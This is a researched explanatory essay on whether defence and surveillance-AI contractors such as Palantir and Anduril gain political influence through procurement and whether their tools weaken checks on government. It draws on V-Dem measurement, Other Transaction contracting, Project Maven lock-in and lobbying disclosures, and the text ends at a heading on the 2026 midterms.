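# Defence contractors, political influence and authoritarian drift in the buying of military and surveillance AI

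## What is the claim, and which links does it need?

Governments buy much of their military and surveillance technology from private companies, and more and more of it uses artificial intelligence, such as software that finds targets in drone footage or sorts through millions of records to pick out people for arrest. The companies that sell it also lobby legislators, donate to political campaigns, recruit former officials and argue in public about which threats a country should prepare for. Some scholars and campaigners think that sales give these companies political influence, which they then use to win more sales. Many of them add that the products weaken the courts, legislatures and civil liberties that restrain the governments buying them.

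One example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company that supplies software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Mollenkamp (2026), in *ICE’s Favorite Companies Pumped More Than $12 Million In Political Dollars*, reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, gave $1 million to a political committee backing Donald Trump in late 2024, just before Trump's second term. The next year, Palantir and ICE announced a $30 million contract, running through 2027, for ImmigrationOS, a platform to track immigrants' movements. ICE also uses a Palantir app called ELITE, which, according to Fortune (2026), turns records from Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other government databases into dossiers on people who may be deportable. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir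 App*, found that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. *ICE Inc*, an investigation by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts Palantir's revenue from ICE at $81.1 million, up 297 per cent on the year before Trump's second inauguration.

The order of these events does not establish that any of them caused the next, though they look like a circle of money, contract, failed check and more money. ICE gave a technical reason for choosing Palantir without competition. Palantir's software was already taking in data from ICE's systems and already had security approval, which can take months to get, according to the justification reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. ICE again named Palantir as the only possible source when it renewed support for ImmigrationOS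 in September 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*. Vendor lock-in, a buyer's dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much or take too long, could explain the repeat sales even if Karp had never donated. So could the administration's determination to deport more people, since it would have wanted more software from some supplier. Palantir told POGO that its commercial business was growing faster than its government work, and did not answer the questions about contributions.

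### The terms

A prime contractor holds a contract directly with the government and answers for the whole job, including its subcontractors' work. American writers often use "the primes" to mean the five largest: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. These five receive about a third of the Defense Department's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Defence-tech firms are a newer and usually venture-funded group that sells software, drones or AI to armed forces and security agencies. They include Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The categories overlap, since Palantir is a prime contractor whenever it signs a contract directly with an agency.

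Procurement is the process by which a government decides what to buy, chooses a supplier and pays it. A company might try to influence any of these steps, and the effects differ. For example, its influence could lead to a bigger budget, or to a different winner for the same budget. American officials can avoid most of the standard contracting rules by using an Other Transaction agreement (OT), a form of purchase they first used for research and prototypes. A product that lasts may become a program of record, with its own continuing line in the military budget.

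The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts buy from or regulate. Michael Obadal, for instance, went from Anduril to become under secretary of the Army. *Profits of War* (Hartung and Semler, 2025), a report on Pentagon contractors, argues that the prospect of a later job matters as much as a past one, because senior officials go easy on companies that might hire them. A list of job changes cannot show whether officials have that motive.

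Authoritarian drift is a gradual weakening of fair elections, civil liberties, or the power of courts and the legislature to check the executive. It can happen without a coup or a dishonest election. For example, a country is drifting if its president ignores court orders and legislative inquiries, even if elections still take place on schedule.

### How researchers measure drift

A widely used measure comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, where they stopped counting the United States as a liberal democracy, rely mostly on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain how they build it. One part, call it E, covers elections: whether they are clean, who may vote, whether elected officials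 really govern, and whether people can organise and speak freely. The other part, L, is the average of three scores, for equality before the law and individual liberty, for the courts' constraints on the executive, and for the legislature's. The two parts combine as follows:

Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The index includes the last term because elections and checks are worth more together than apart. The exponent gives a country with a middling electoral score (E = 0.5) and perfect checks (L = 1) an index of exactly 0.5. Drift can lower the index even when elections hold steady. If a country's E stays at 0.8 while L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its index drops from about 0.72 to 0.54.

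Most of the underlying scores rely on expert judgement. V-Dem points out that anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but somebody who knows the country has to judge whether it does so in practice. V-Dem typically collects ratings from five experts for each country and year. About 85 per cent of its experts are academics, and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. Some experts rate more harshly than others, so V-Dem adjusts the ratings with a statistical model that estimates each expert's reliability and use of the scale, partly from how they score the same invented cases. It then publishes a range around each estimate, and treats a change as real only when the ranges for the two years do not overlap.

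The main weakness is that experts may all change their standards together. A model can detect one gloomy rater among five by comparing that person with the other four, but it has much less to go on if all five grow gloomier over the same decade. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng pressed this objection. They compared V-Dem's scores with indicators that need little judgement and found that the two had diverged in recent years, with the indicators showing little of the decline that the experts reported.

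Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested one version of the objection, that experts' pessimism about the world lowers their ratings of their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, of whom 88 per cent believed that democracy had declined worldwide. Half were asked about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and half were asked afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), those asked about the global trend first rated their own countries 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts also rated the trend in restaurant quality in their countries, and asking the global question first did lower those scores, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep their judgement of their own subject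 separate from their general mood.

That is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error on the democracy result is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants, and a single survey question is a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news. Several of the researchers also help to run V-Dem. But *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* offers further reassurance. It used surveys of scholars about American democracy and found that those who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest. Little and Meng also limit their own claim. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they write that they are not arguing that any particular country has the wrong score, and that they did not test directly for bias among the experts.

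The index therefore gives reasonable, though not conclusive, grounds for thinking that checks have weakened in a given country. It does not show why, because a country's score can fall for unrelated reasons in the same year that its police buy new software.

### From Eisenhower to the iron triangle

Suspicion of people who profit from war is very old. Salisbury's doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (2024), quotes a line from Aristophanes wishing pirates and a diet of barley on any spear-maker who calls for war to improve his trade. This suspicion took its modern form in the United States after 1945, when the country first kept a large arms industry going in peacetime.

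The sociologist C. Wright Mills described the arrangement in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the leaders of the corporations, the state and the armed forces belonged to overlapping circles and together made the major national decisions. He called this a "triangle of power". Mills thought military leaders were gaining power at the expense of politicians and businessmen, while today's critics mostly worry about the companies.

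President Dwight Eisenhower gave the idea its name in his farewell broadcast of January 1961. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, the former general said that the country had an "imperative need" for a permanent arms industry. He then warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", and asked Americans never to let it endanger their liberties or democratic processes. His warning covered both the influence and the damage it could do to democracy, but he did not say that the damage had already happened. In a less quoted passage, he added that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

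Twenty years later the analyst Gordon Adams made the idea more specific by describing an "iron triangle" of the defence bureaucracy (including the military), the legislature and the arms industry. Each has something the others want: the legislature votes the money, the military chooses the weapons, and the companies provide jobs and campaign funds. Adams thought that the three worked hard to keep outsiders away and eventually came to believe that they were serving the public interest. On this account, the triangle can hold without anyone in it acting in bad faith.

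Salisbury calls the phrase "military-industrial complex" both "widely known and largely vague", and notes that writers nearly always use it as an accusation, often while complaining about something else. She objects that the triangle leaves out universities and other important institutions, and that it treats each corner as a single actor, when one part of the industry may want quite different things from another. She also finds it too rigid to allow for change from outside, such as the shift in the 2010s, when the military began to need technology that the primes did not make. She doesn't think anyone designed the system, and takes the waste and the weapons that do not work as evidence that nobody is in charge. She proposes to treat it as an "assemblage", a loose and changing collection of parts whose combined effects nobody planned.

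Her description fits the history better, but a system that can take almost any shape is hard to test. Hartung and Semler make the more definite claim that the arms industry turns profit into political power and political power into profit. Either half of that claim could be true without the other, so it makes sense to examine them separately.

### Four links and two loops

Let P stand for procurement of military and surveillance AI, I for the contractors' political influence, and A for how far the checks on the executive have weakened. The full claim needs four links.

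- P raises I. Contracts give companies money for lobbyists and donations, and employees in legislators' home districts.
- I raises P. Lobbying, donations and well-placed former officials lead a government to buy more than it otherwise would.
- P raises A. Officials turn the tools on critics, or use them in ways that courts and legislators cannot follow.
- A raises P. Rulers who face fewer checks buy more of these tools, because they want them and because fewer people can refuse.

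In the spending loop, P raises I and I raises P. In the control loop, P raises A and A raises P. Either loop can exist without the other. A company might use lobbying to keep winning submarine contracts, at great cost to taxpayers but with no effect on anybody's right to protest. A government that builds its own surveillance system, or owns the company that does, can sustain the control loop without any lobbyists.

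Simple algebra helps to show how the loops interact. What follows is an illustration: the numbers are invented, the units are arbitrary, and nobody has estimated these coefficients. Suppose that

I = aP

A = cP

P = s + bI + dA

Here s is the spending that would happen anyway, because of a war, a rival's arsenal or a policy that voters asked for. The letters a, b, c and d are the strengths of the four links. Putting the first two lines into the third gives P = s + abP + cdP, and therefore

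P = s / (1 − ab − cd)

as long as ab + cd is below 1. (At 1 or above, each round of spending sets off another at least as large, and the total has no limit. Real budgets do.)

Set s to 1 and every coefficient to 0.5. The first unit of spending creates 0.5 of influence and 0.5 of weakened checks. Each of these sends back 0.25 of new spending, so the second round adds 0.5. The third adds 0.25, the fourth 0.125, and so on towards a total of 2. Spending is double what it would have been, and A is 1. Other settings give quite different results:

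| Setting (s = 1) | Spending P | Weakened checks A |
|---|---|---|
| All four links at 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Contracts bring no influence (a = 0), the rest at 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Tools do not weaken checks (c = 0), the rest at 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Only c at 0.5, the rest at 0, so no loop at all | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All four links at 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| All four links at 0.65 | 6.45 | 4.19 |

If a is zero, the companies have no influence, but two thirds of the damage to checks remains. In a world like this, campaign finance reform would therefore be a partial remedy. If c is zero, the spending loop still runs and the government still buys a third more than it otherwise would. Governance is unchanged, however, so the complaint is about waste.

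In the fourth and fifth rows, A is 0.5 when c alone is at 0.5 and there is no loop, but only 0.1 when all four links are at 0.1 and both loops exist. So finding a loop is weak evidence of how much harm it does. The strength of each link matters more, especially the link from the tools to the checks. The last row shows how steeply the effects climb when all the links are fairly strong.

The algebra uses a single c for all procurement, although c is presumably close to zero for a missile interceptor and may not be for a database of residents. It also omits any direct path from I to A, such as a donation that helps elect a leader who then weakens the courts.

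### What evidence would count

The best test of whether P raises I would compare companies that narrowly won a contract with companies that narrowly lost one. If the winners' lobbying and donations then grow faster, contracts are increasing influence. Total spending is much weaker evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with Pentagon work raised their defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. But companies also lobby in the hope of a first contract, so a rising total doesn't show whether contracts led to the lobbying.

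It is harder to establish that I raises P, because a government that wants more weapons will pay contractors more whatever the contractors do. Hartung and Semler show that the value of Pentagon contracts generally rises and falls with the Pentagon's budget. Contracts also grew as a share of that budget, from 41 per cent in the 1990s to 54 per cent in 2020–2024, but a preference for outsourcing could explain that growth as well as lobbying could. Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies, or similar bids, that differ mainly in their political connections. Even then, a connected company that wins may only be taking business from a rival, and only growth in the total counts as I raising P. Hartung and Semler leave open whether the defence-tech firms will take money from the five big primes or whether the budget will grow to satisfy both.

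Evidence that P raises A has to show that checks on the government have weakened. A purchase does not show this, and neither does a single abuse if a court or newspaper exposes it and the agency stops. Researchers would want to see judges, legislators, journalists or protesters become less able to constrain the government after it buys the tools, compared with those in similar places that did not buy them. The missing privacy assessment for ELITE is a small piece of such evidence, because a legal safeguard failed. It would be stronger evidence if the agency had previously published assessments for comparable tools, and weaker if the agency had long neglected them.

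To show that A raises P, researchers must find that checks on government weakened before the purchases, and that the purchases exceed what any threat would explain. Unrest complicates this because it can lead a government both to curb the courts and to buy cameras. Researchers can address the problem with an instrumental variable, an outside cause of one factor that helps separate that factor's effect from coincidence. Rain keeps people at home, for example, so the weather makes some towns more prone to protest than others for reasons unrelated to police budgets. Researchers can then compare what those towns buy, as economists have done with facial recognition in China. The method works only if the weather affects purchases solely through protest. It also measures how rulers respond to unrest, which is close to A raising P but not the same. To test whether A raises P, researchers would need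 places where the checks had weakened for some outside reason.

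## Who sells military and surveillance AI, and how do governments buy it?

The Pentagon committed a record $521 billion to unclassified contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). It is hard to establish how much of that paid for AI, because the technology often comes as part of something bigger, such as a drone or a missile-defence system, and the intelligence agencies can keep their spending secret. The companies selling it are easier to identify.

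### The suppliers

The five big primes are what remains of more than 75 companies. In the autumn of 1993, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited about two dozen defence executives to a Pentagon dinner, later known as the "Last Supper", and told them to expect deep and lasting cuts now that the Cold War was over. The companies spent the next two decades merging. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, tells this story to explain how the military lost touch with commercial technology.

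The prime contractors are still far larger than their new competitors. In *The Business of Military AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) calculated that Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and RTX $35 billion. Anduril took in $912 million and Palantir $903 million, together about a third of one per cent of the Pentagon's total. But over the past decade, Anduril's defence revenue grew by a median of 143 per cent a year, and Palantir's by 54 per cent.

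Palantir started in 2003, with early money from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm. Its software connects databases that were built separately, so an analyst can search them together and see the results on a map. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey and others founded in 2017, makes drones, munitions and surveillance towers. These products run on a common software platform called Lattice, which merges feeds from many sensors and alerts an operator to anything suspicious.

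General technology companies sell computing power and AI models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a large military cloud contract since 2022. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes using their models. In spring 2026 several technology companies agreed to supply AI on classified networks. Less familiar suppliers include Scale AI, which has earned more than $100 million since 2021 from labelling data for the Army, and data brokers, which have sold phone location records to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

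Many of these companies also depend on one another. The military has used Anthropic's model, Claude, through Palantir's software, and the drone makers Shield AI and Saildrone rely on Palantir for important components. Palantir can therefore gain when another company wins a contract.

### Ceilings and commitments

News reports usually quote a contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend under it. In 2025 the U.S. Army merged its 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement lasting up to ten years, and said the ceiling did not commit it to buying anything. In March 2026 the Army signed a similar agreement with Anduril to replace more than 120 separate purchases. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters (DroneXL, 2026). The first order under the Anduril agreement was for $87 million (DefenseScoop, 2026).

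Spending can fall far short of the ceiling. The Army planned to buy augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft over ten years, but cut the programme back after technical problems. The figures are in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

| Agreement | Ceiling | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Army software (2025) | $10 billion | Nothing at signing |
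| Anduril, Army purchases (2026) | $20 billion | $87 million in the first order |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, cloud computing (2022) | $9 billion | $1 billion by early 2026 |
| Microsoft, headsets | $21.9 billion | About $1.4 billion by April 2025 |

Palantir's ceiling averages $1 billion a year over ten years, slightly more than the company earned from all its defence work in 2025. Anduril's averages $2 billion a year, more than twice its 2025 figure. Individual orders are much smaller. In September 2026, for example, the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernise the Army's ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

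A contract ceiling guarantees no sales, but it still has some value to the company. Steckman called the Anduril agreement "an ordering guide" that any federal buyer can use, which makes later sales easier.

### From pitch to production

If the Army wanted software that spots small drones, under the standard rules it would write detailed requirements, invite formal bids and score them against preset criteria. A losing company could then delay the contract by filing a protest. A newer way of buying avoids most of this process.

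It starts with a commercial solutions opening, a short pitch process. The Army describes its problem, and companies respond with brief papers, slides or video demonstrations. Officials can judge each idea on its merits and choose several. The process legally counts as a competition even without a formal round of bidding, which becomes important at the production stage.

The Army then signs a prototype OT with one or more of the companies. The standard contracting regulations, the Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who will own the software and the data. The company also doesn't have to supply certified cost data. On large standard contracts with little price competition, the government can demand this data to check that the price is fair.

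Congress requires a prototype OT to involve a "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution to a significant extent, unless the companies share the cost or a senior official approves an exception. But the definition of nontraditional is broad enough to include Microsoft, and Toh and Ayoub found that the prime contractors often qualify too.

If the prototype works, the Army can move to a production OT and buy the software in quantity without a second competition. Rivals cannot bid for the production work, which is usually a much bigger job, and it is unclear how far they can challenge the decision in court. According to the Bulletin, the Pentagon sends Congress a list of OTs every year but does not publish it, and USA Spending, the website where people normally look up government contracts, does not include OTs.

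Congress opened this last step in the defence authorisation act for 2016, with an amendment of fewer than 150 words. Until then, a start-up with a successful prototype could run out of money while it waited for a production contract, a gap that the industry calls the "valley of death". Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office (now the Defense Innovation Unit), noticed what the amendment allowed, and her office began to combine OTs with the pitch process.

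TITAN, a vehicle-mounted station that uses AI to suggest targets from sensor data, is a recent example of a system moving from prototype to production. Lawrence (2026), in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, reports that Palantir beat RTX in 2024 to a $178.4 million deal for ten prototypes. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight more stations, for $127 million to Palantir and $65 million to Anduril. The average cost per station rose from about $18 million to $24 million, but the published figures don't show whether the price increased, because the mix of vehicles differs and the totals may include other work.

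### How much money goes through OTs, and to whom?

The Pentagon made about 1,700 OT awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, according to the Bulletin. GAO estimates spending at $1.8 billion in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Prototypes accounted for 90 per cent of the spending between 2021 and 2024, so production without a second competition is still a small part of the total, but it is growing and reached about $2 billion in 2024.

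The Pentagon keeps poor records of these agreements. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many OTs it had, what they were worth or which had gone into production. GAO found similar problems in 2025. For example, the Pentagon had told Congress that prototype OTs had led to 48 standard production contracts, but only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts. Officials said they had accidentally left a field off the form they sent out.

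It is also unclear who ends up with the money. About half of the prototype spending goes through consortia, groups of companies whose managers pass the work on to members. GAO found that 395 of 2,431 recent consortium records named the manager instead of the company doing the work. Toh and Ayoub write that most OT money has gone to the primes. GAO's table of top recipients is not enough to check this, because four traditional contractors received 13 per cent directly and consortium managers received another 39 per cent to distribute. The Pentagon also reported that 94 per cent of the money went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional contractors, but it does not know how much those contractors were paid.

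In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless told the Pentagon to make OTs and commercial solutions openings the default for buying software, a change that technology companies had lobbied for. In April an executive order from President Trump extended the preference for OTs to defence purchases generally. The number of OTs for information technology rose from 2,590 to 2,797 in fiscal 2025, according to GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), but GovSpend, a company that sells procurement data, found that OT spending across the government fell slightly.

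### Maven and vendor lock-in

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI, because the military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner, but thousands of its employees protested in 2018 and the company did not renew its contract. Palantir soon became the main supplier and the project continued, so at that stage the Pentagon could replace even a company as large as Google fairly quickly.

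Palantir would be much harder to replace now. Its Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike them. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

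In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop (2026) found in budget documents that the Pentagon planned to spend $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget line that includes Maven, and asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. Palantir will not receive all of this money. A related request for $2.3 billion also covers a companion system called the Joint Fires Network, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

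Switching suppliers is difficult partly because the military's sensors often produce data in their own formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to carry printouts from one terminal to another. CSIS reports that the version of Maven used by the command responsible for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A new supplier would have to reconnect them all while keeping the old system running.

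Training adds to the cost. In *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not start serious work on training and maintenance until a product becomes a program of record. Feinberg's order therefore encourages them to build courses, manuals and support teams around one company's software.

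Integrating Maven with other systems can also be slow. This became clear when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose model was only one component of Maven. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he could not simply turn on a competitor's model because connecting software to classified networks takes so much work.

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Palantir would be locked in "for a decade" if Maven became the main platform for commanding forces. Palantir responds to such concerns by pointing out that its software accepts other companies' products and works with different AI models. This helps customers replace individual components but does little to help them replace Palantir itself.

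Maven may also keep growing because it is good. Probasco thinks it spread because people like it, and that it would have spread more slowly with the formal status it is now getting. Contract renewals do not show whether the Pentagon is satisfied or locked in, since either could lead it to renew. Better evidence would be whether the government owns the connections between Maven and its data sources and could give them to a competitor. Companies can negotiate to keep such rights under an OT. As at ICE, lock-in could bring Palantir repeat sales without any political influence.

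### What venture investors want

The value of venture deals in defence technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to about $50 billion in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026). Venture funds generally expect most of their companies to disappoint and rely on a few to grow enormously. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, about 66 times its US defence revenue for 2025, a valuation that is hard to justify unless sales grow many times over.

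This affects what the companies offer. An investor who needs fast growth will prefer a product that a company can develop once and sell repeatedly, such as a software licence or a cheap drone, to a one-off project that takes fifteen years. Having something impressive to demonstrate before the next round of fundraising also helps. Some firms have moved into defence because money is available there. Sion Power, which made batteries for electric cars, now promotes them for military drones.

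Phenomenal World argues that governments are also adopting the short-term outlook of private finance in their procurement, and gives Britain as an example. The British government now wants some contracts to take between three months and two years, plans to spend a tenth of its equipment budget on novel technology, and is setting up a group of investors to advise it. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, has written that a conscientious military should not adopt the motto "move fast and break things".

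Venture funding can protect taxpayers, though, because a company can develop a product with its investors' money and offer it to the government finished. If nobody wants it, the investors bear the loss. Mathews (2026) reports that the Pentagon is also moving from small pilots with these companies to large fixed-price deals, which generally leave the supplier to pay for overruns. The evidence that venture money distorts what the military buys is mostly about incentives. To see whether venture money makes the products worse, researchers would need to compare similar products from venture-funded and other companies.

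### The case for the new system

The reformers have a serious complaint about the old system. Officials could spend years writing detailed requirements for a product, by which time the technology had changed. Companies had to set up special accounting systems to sell to the government, and risked losing control of their intellectual property. The prime contractors already had the accountants and lawyers for this, so the rules protected them from competitors. Most technology companies could make more money elsewhere with less trouble. Dailey said that in Silicon Valley the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer".

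This left soldiers with worse tools. Christian Brose, a former Senate aide who now works for Anduril, has described watching service members switch between a dozen chat windows and copy information from one machine to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Palantir had to sue in 2016 to win a contract with the Army, relying on a 1990s law that requires agencies to consider commercial products before developing their own. The reformers see all of this as dangerous while China is modernising its forces quickly.

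In a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, the US military lawyer Bowne (2023) tested part of this argument by surveying and interviewing decision-makers at AI companies. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but its contracts put them off. They wanted to work on the problem with the people who would use the product, adjust it as they went and sign quickly. Bowne concludes that OTs suit them better than standard contracts. Companies have an obvious interest in easier terms, though, and the thesis examines what makes them willing to sell. It doesn't show that the military gets better products as a result.

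### Does it work better?

The reformers are probably right that OTs are faster, at least to sign. Space Force officials told GAO that an OT cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five. The Army used OTs in 2018 and 2019 for an urgently needed air-defence vehicle and fielded the first vehicles by 2021. But projects that are signed quickly can still be delivered late. The Pentagon began a computer system for background checks with a prototype OT in 2018, planned to finish it in 2019, and was still paying for it in 2025, after $324 million and repeated delays. Nobody has compared a large set of similar projects under the two kinds of agreement, and the Pentagon's records would make that difficult.

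There is also some evidence that newcomers can now beat incumbents, as Palantir did with TITAN. It is less certain that the market will stay open to the next newcomer. Palantir won 40 per cent of the unclassified money spent through commercial solutions openings in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026), but this amounted to only $27 million, most of it from one award. The large enterprise agreements are more concerning because they make it easy for an office to order more from a company that the Army already uses.

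The evidence on cost is less favourable. GAO looked at 18 weapons programmes that had used prototype OTs and found that ten planned to return to standard contracts for production. Officials said they wanted to see the contractors' costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. Their caution deserves weight because they had used OTs and liked them for prototypes. But GAO did not choose the programmes to be representative, and most were for missiles, air defence or satellites. One of the two programmes that planned to go directly into production was mainly software, which officials thought suited the faster route.

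Overcharging is also an old problem in defence. Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine after officials classed it as a commercial item, which exempted it from the cost rules. Toh and Ayoub take this as a warning, because the Pentagon has applied the same exemption to Palantir's Maven licences. The case suggests that prices rise when officials cannot see costs. But Honeywell is a long-established contractor, so the case is weak evidence that the old system stopped suppliers from overcharging.

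Maven is the reformers' best example of improved performance. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched the output of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. That is a very large gain, even allowing for the differences between an exercise and a war and for twenty years of other improvements in technology. But the gain is in speed and staffing, and it does not show how often the targets were the right ones.

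Other products have done badly. Most of the soldiers who tried Microsoft's headset reported at least one physical impairment, and the Army handed the work to Anduril. The Navy had to halt an exercise off California when it had trouble controlling drone boats running Anduril's software. Anduril said that it later fixed the problem, and that the point of testing is to find faults before they matter in the field. That is a fair defence if somebody does the testing, but in 2025 Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons and ended its contractor support, so there will be fewer independent results for judging the next generation of products.

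## What do contractors spend on politics, and what does it buy?

American companies must disclose much of what they spend on politics. A company that employs lobbyists reports each quarter how much it spent lobbying the federal government, what subjects it raised, and which chambers of Congress or agencies it contacted. Federal candidates and political committees must name anyone who gives them more than $200, along with the donor's employer. A company cannot donate its own money to a federal candidate, but it can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from employees and passes them on in limited amounts. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, but their executives can give as individuals.

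These rules leave a good deal undisclosed. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying does not have to register, so a company can pay a well-connected person for advice without reporting it. The forms don't show which legislators a lobbyist met or what the lobbyist asked for. When Palantir hired Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator from Alaska, in June 2026, his registration listed defence, as well as science and technology, but named no bill, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Some nonprofit groups can also pay for political advertising without naming their donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this spending, which critics call dark money, comes from contractors.

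Totals by employer can mislead too. Purge Palantir's *The Palantir Payroll*, a campaign group's tally of election filings, counts donations from Palantir's PAC and from people who named the company as their employer. Five people gave 85 per cent of the employees' money since 2006. But the tally leaves out additional donations from Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder, because he reported working for other companies. Money spent on promoting ideas doesn't appear in these filings either. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a watchdog's investigation of Palantir, describes a foundation the company set up to influence policy debates in Washington through academic papers and conferences.

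### How much they spend

The nine AI companies that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied raised their defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 per cent. Both increases started from a low base. The Pentagon had set aside more than $5.8 billion for work with the nine companies in the last fiscal year, so they spent about 13 cents on defence lobbying for every $100 of expected business.

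The Bulletin picked the nine companies because they had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office, or owned a large stake in a company that had. A sample of winners cannot show whether lobbying helps a company win, because it leaves out those that lobbied and won nothing. Anthropic and xAI, which both have Pentagon agreements, did not exist a decade ago, so some of the growth in AI companies' lobbying probably comes from new companies. Lobbying forms also list one total for all the subjects a company raised, so any figure for defence alone is partly a matter of judgement.

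The five big primes still spend far more. The Bulletin describes the gap as millions of dollars versus hundreds of millions. *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, counted 869 lobbyists working on military issues. The industry's largest donors support both parties, which makes sense for companies that will need contracts whoever wins. Each of the top five defence contributors gave at least $500,000 to each party in 2024, according to *How Election Shocks Impact Markets* (2025), a study of share prices around elections.

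Palantir is catching up with the primes, and in one quarter it spent more on lobbying than Northrop Grumman, as the Tech Transparency Project found. Its annual total rose from roughly $2 million in 2020 to more than $6 million in 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. Legis1 gives these quarterly totals from the company's disclosures:

| Quarter | Palantir's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
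| April to June 2025 | $1.64 million |
| July to September 2025 | $1.23 million |
| October to December 2025 | $1.61 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.98 million |
| April to June 2026 | $2.08 million |

Palantir's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 was 27 per cent higher than a year earlier. Its sales to the US government grew much faster, rising 96 per cent in a year to $953 million in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026). If contracts raise lobbying, they do not seem to raise it in proportion. A newcomer may lobby heavily to win government business while it has few contracts, and its sales may then grow faster than its lobbying.

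Lobbying is also cheap relative to government sales. If it had accounted for just one per cent of Palantir's government sales that quarter, it would have brought in about $9.5 million in revenue for about $2 million. A company could therefore have good reason to lobby even if the effect were too small for researchers to detect.

### The 2026 midterms

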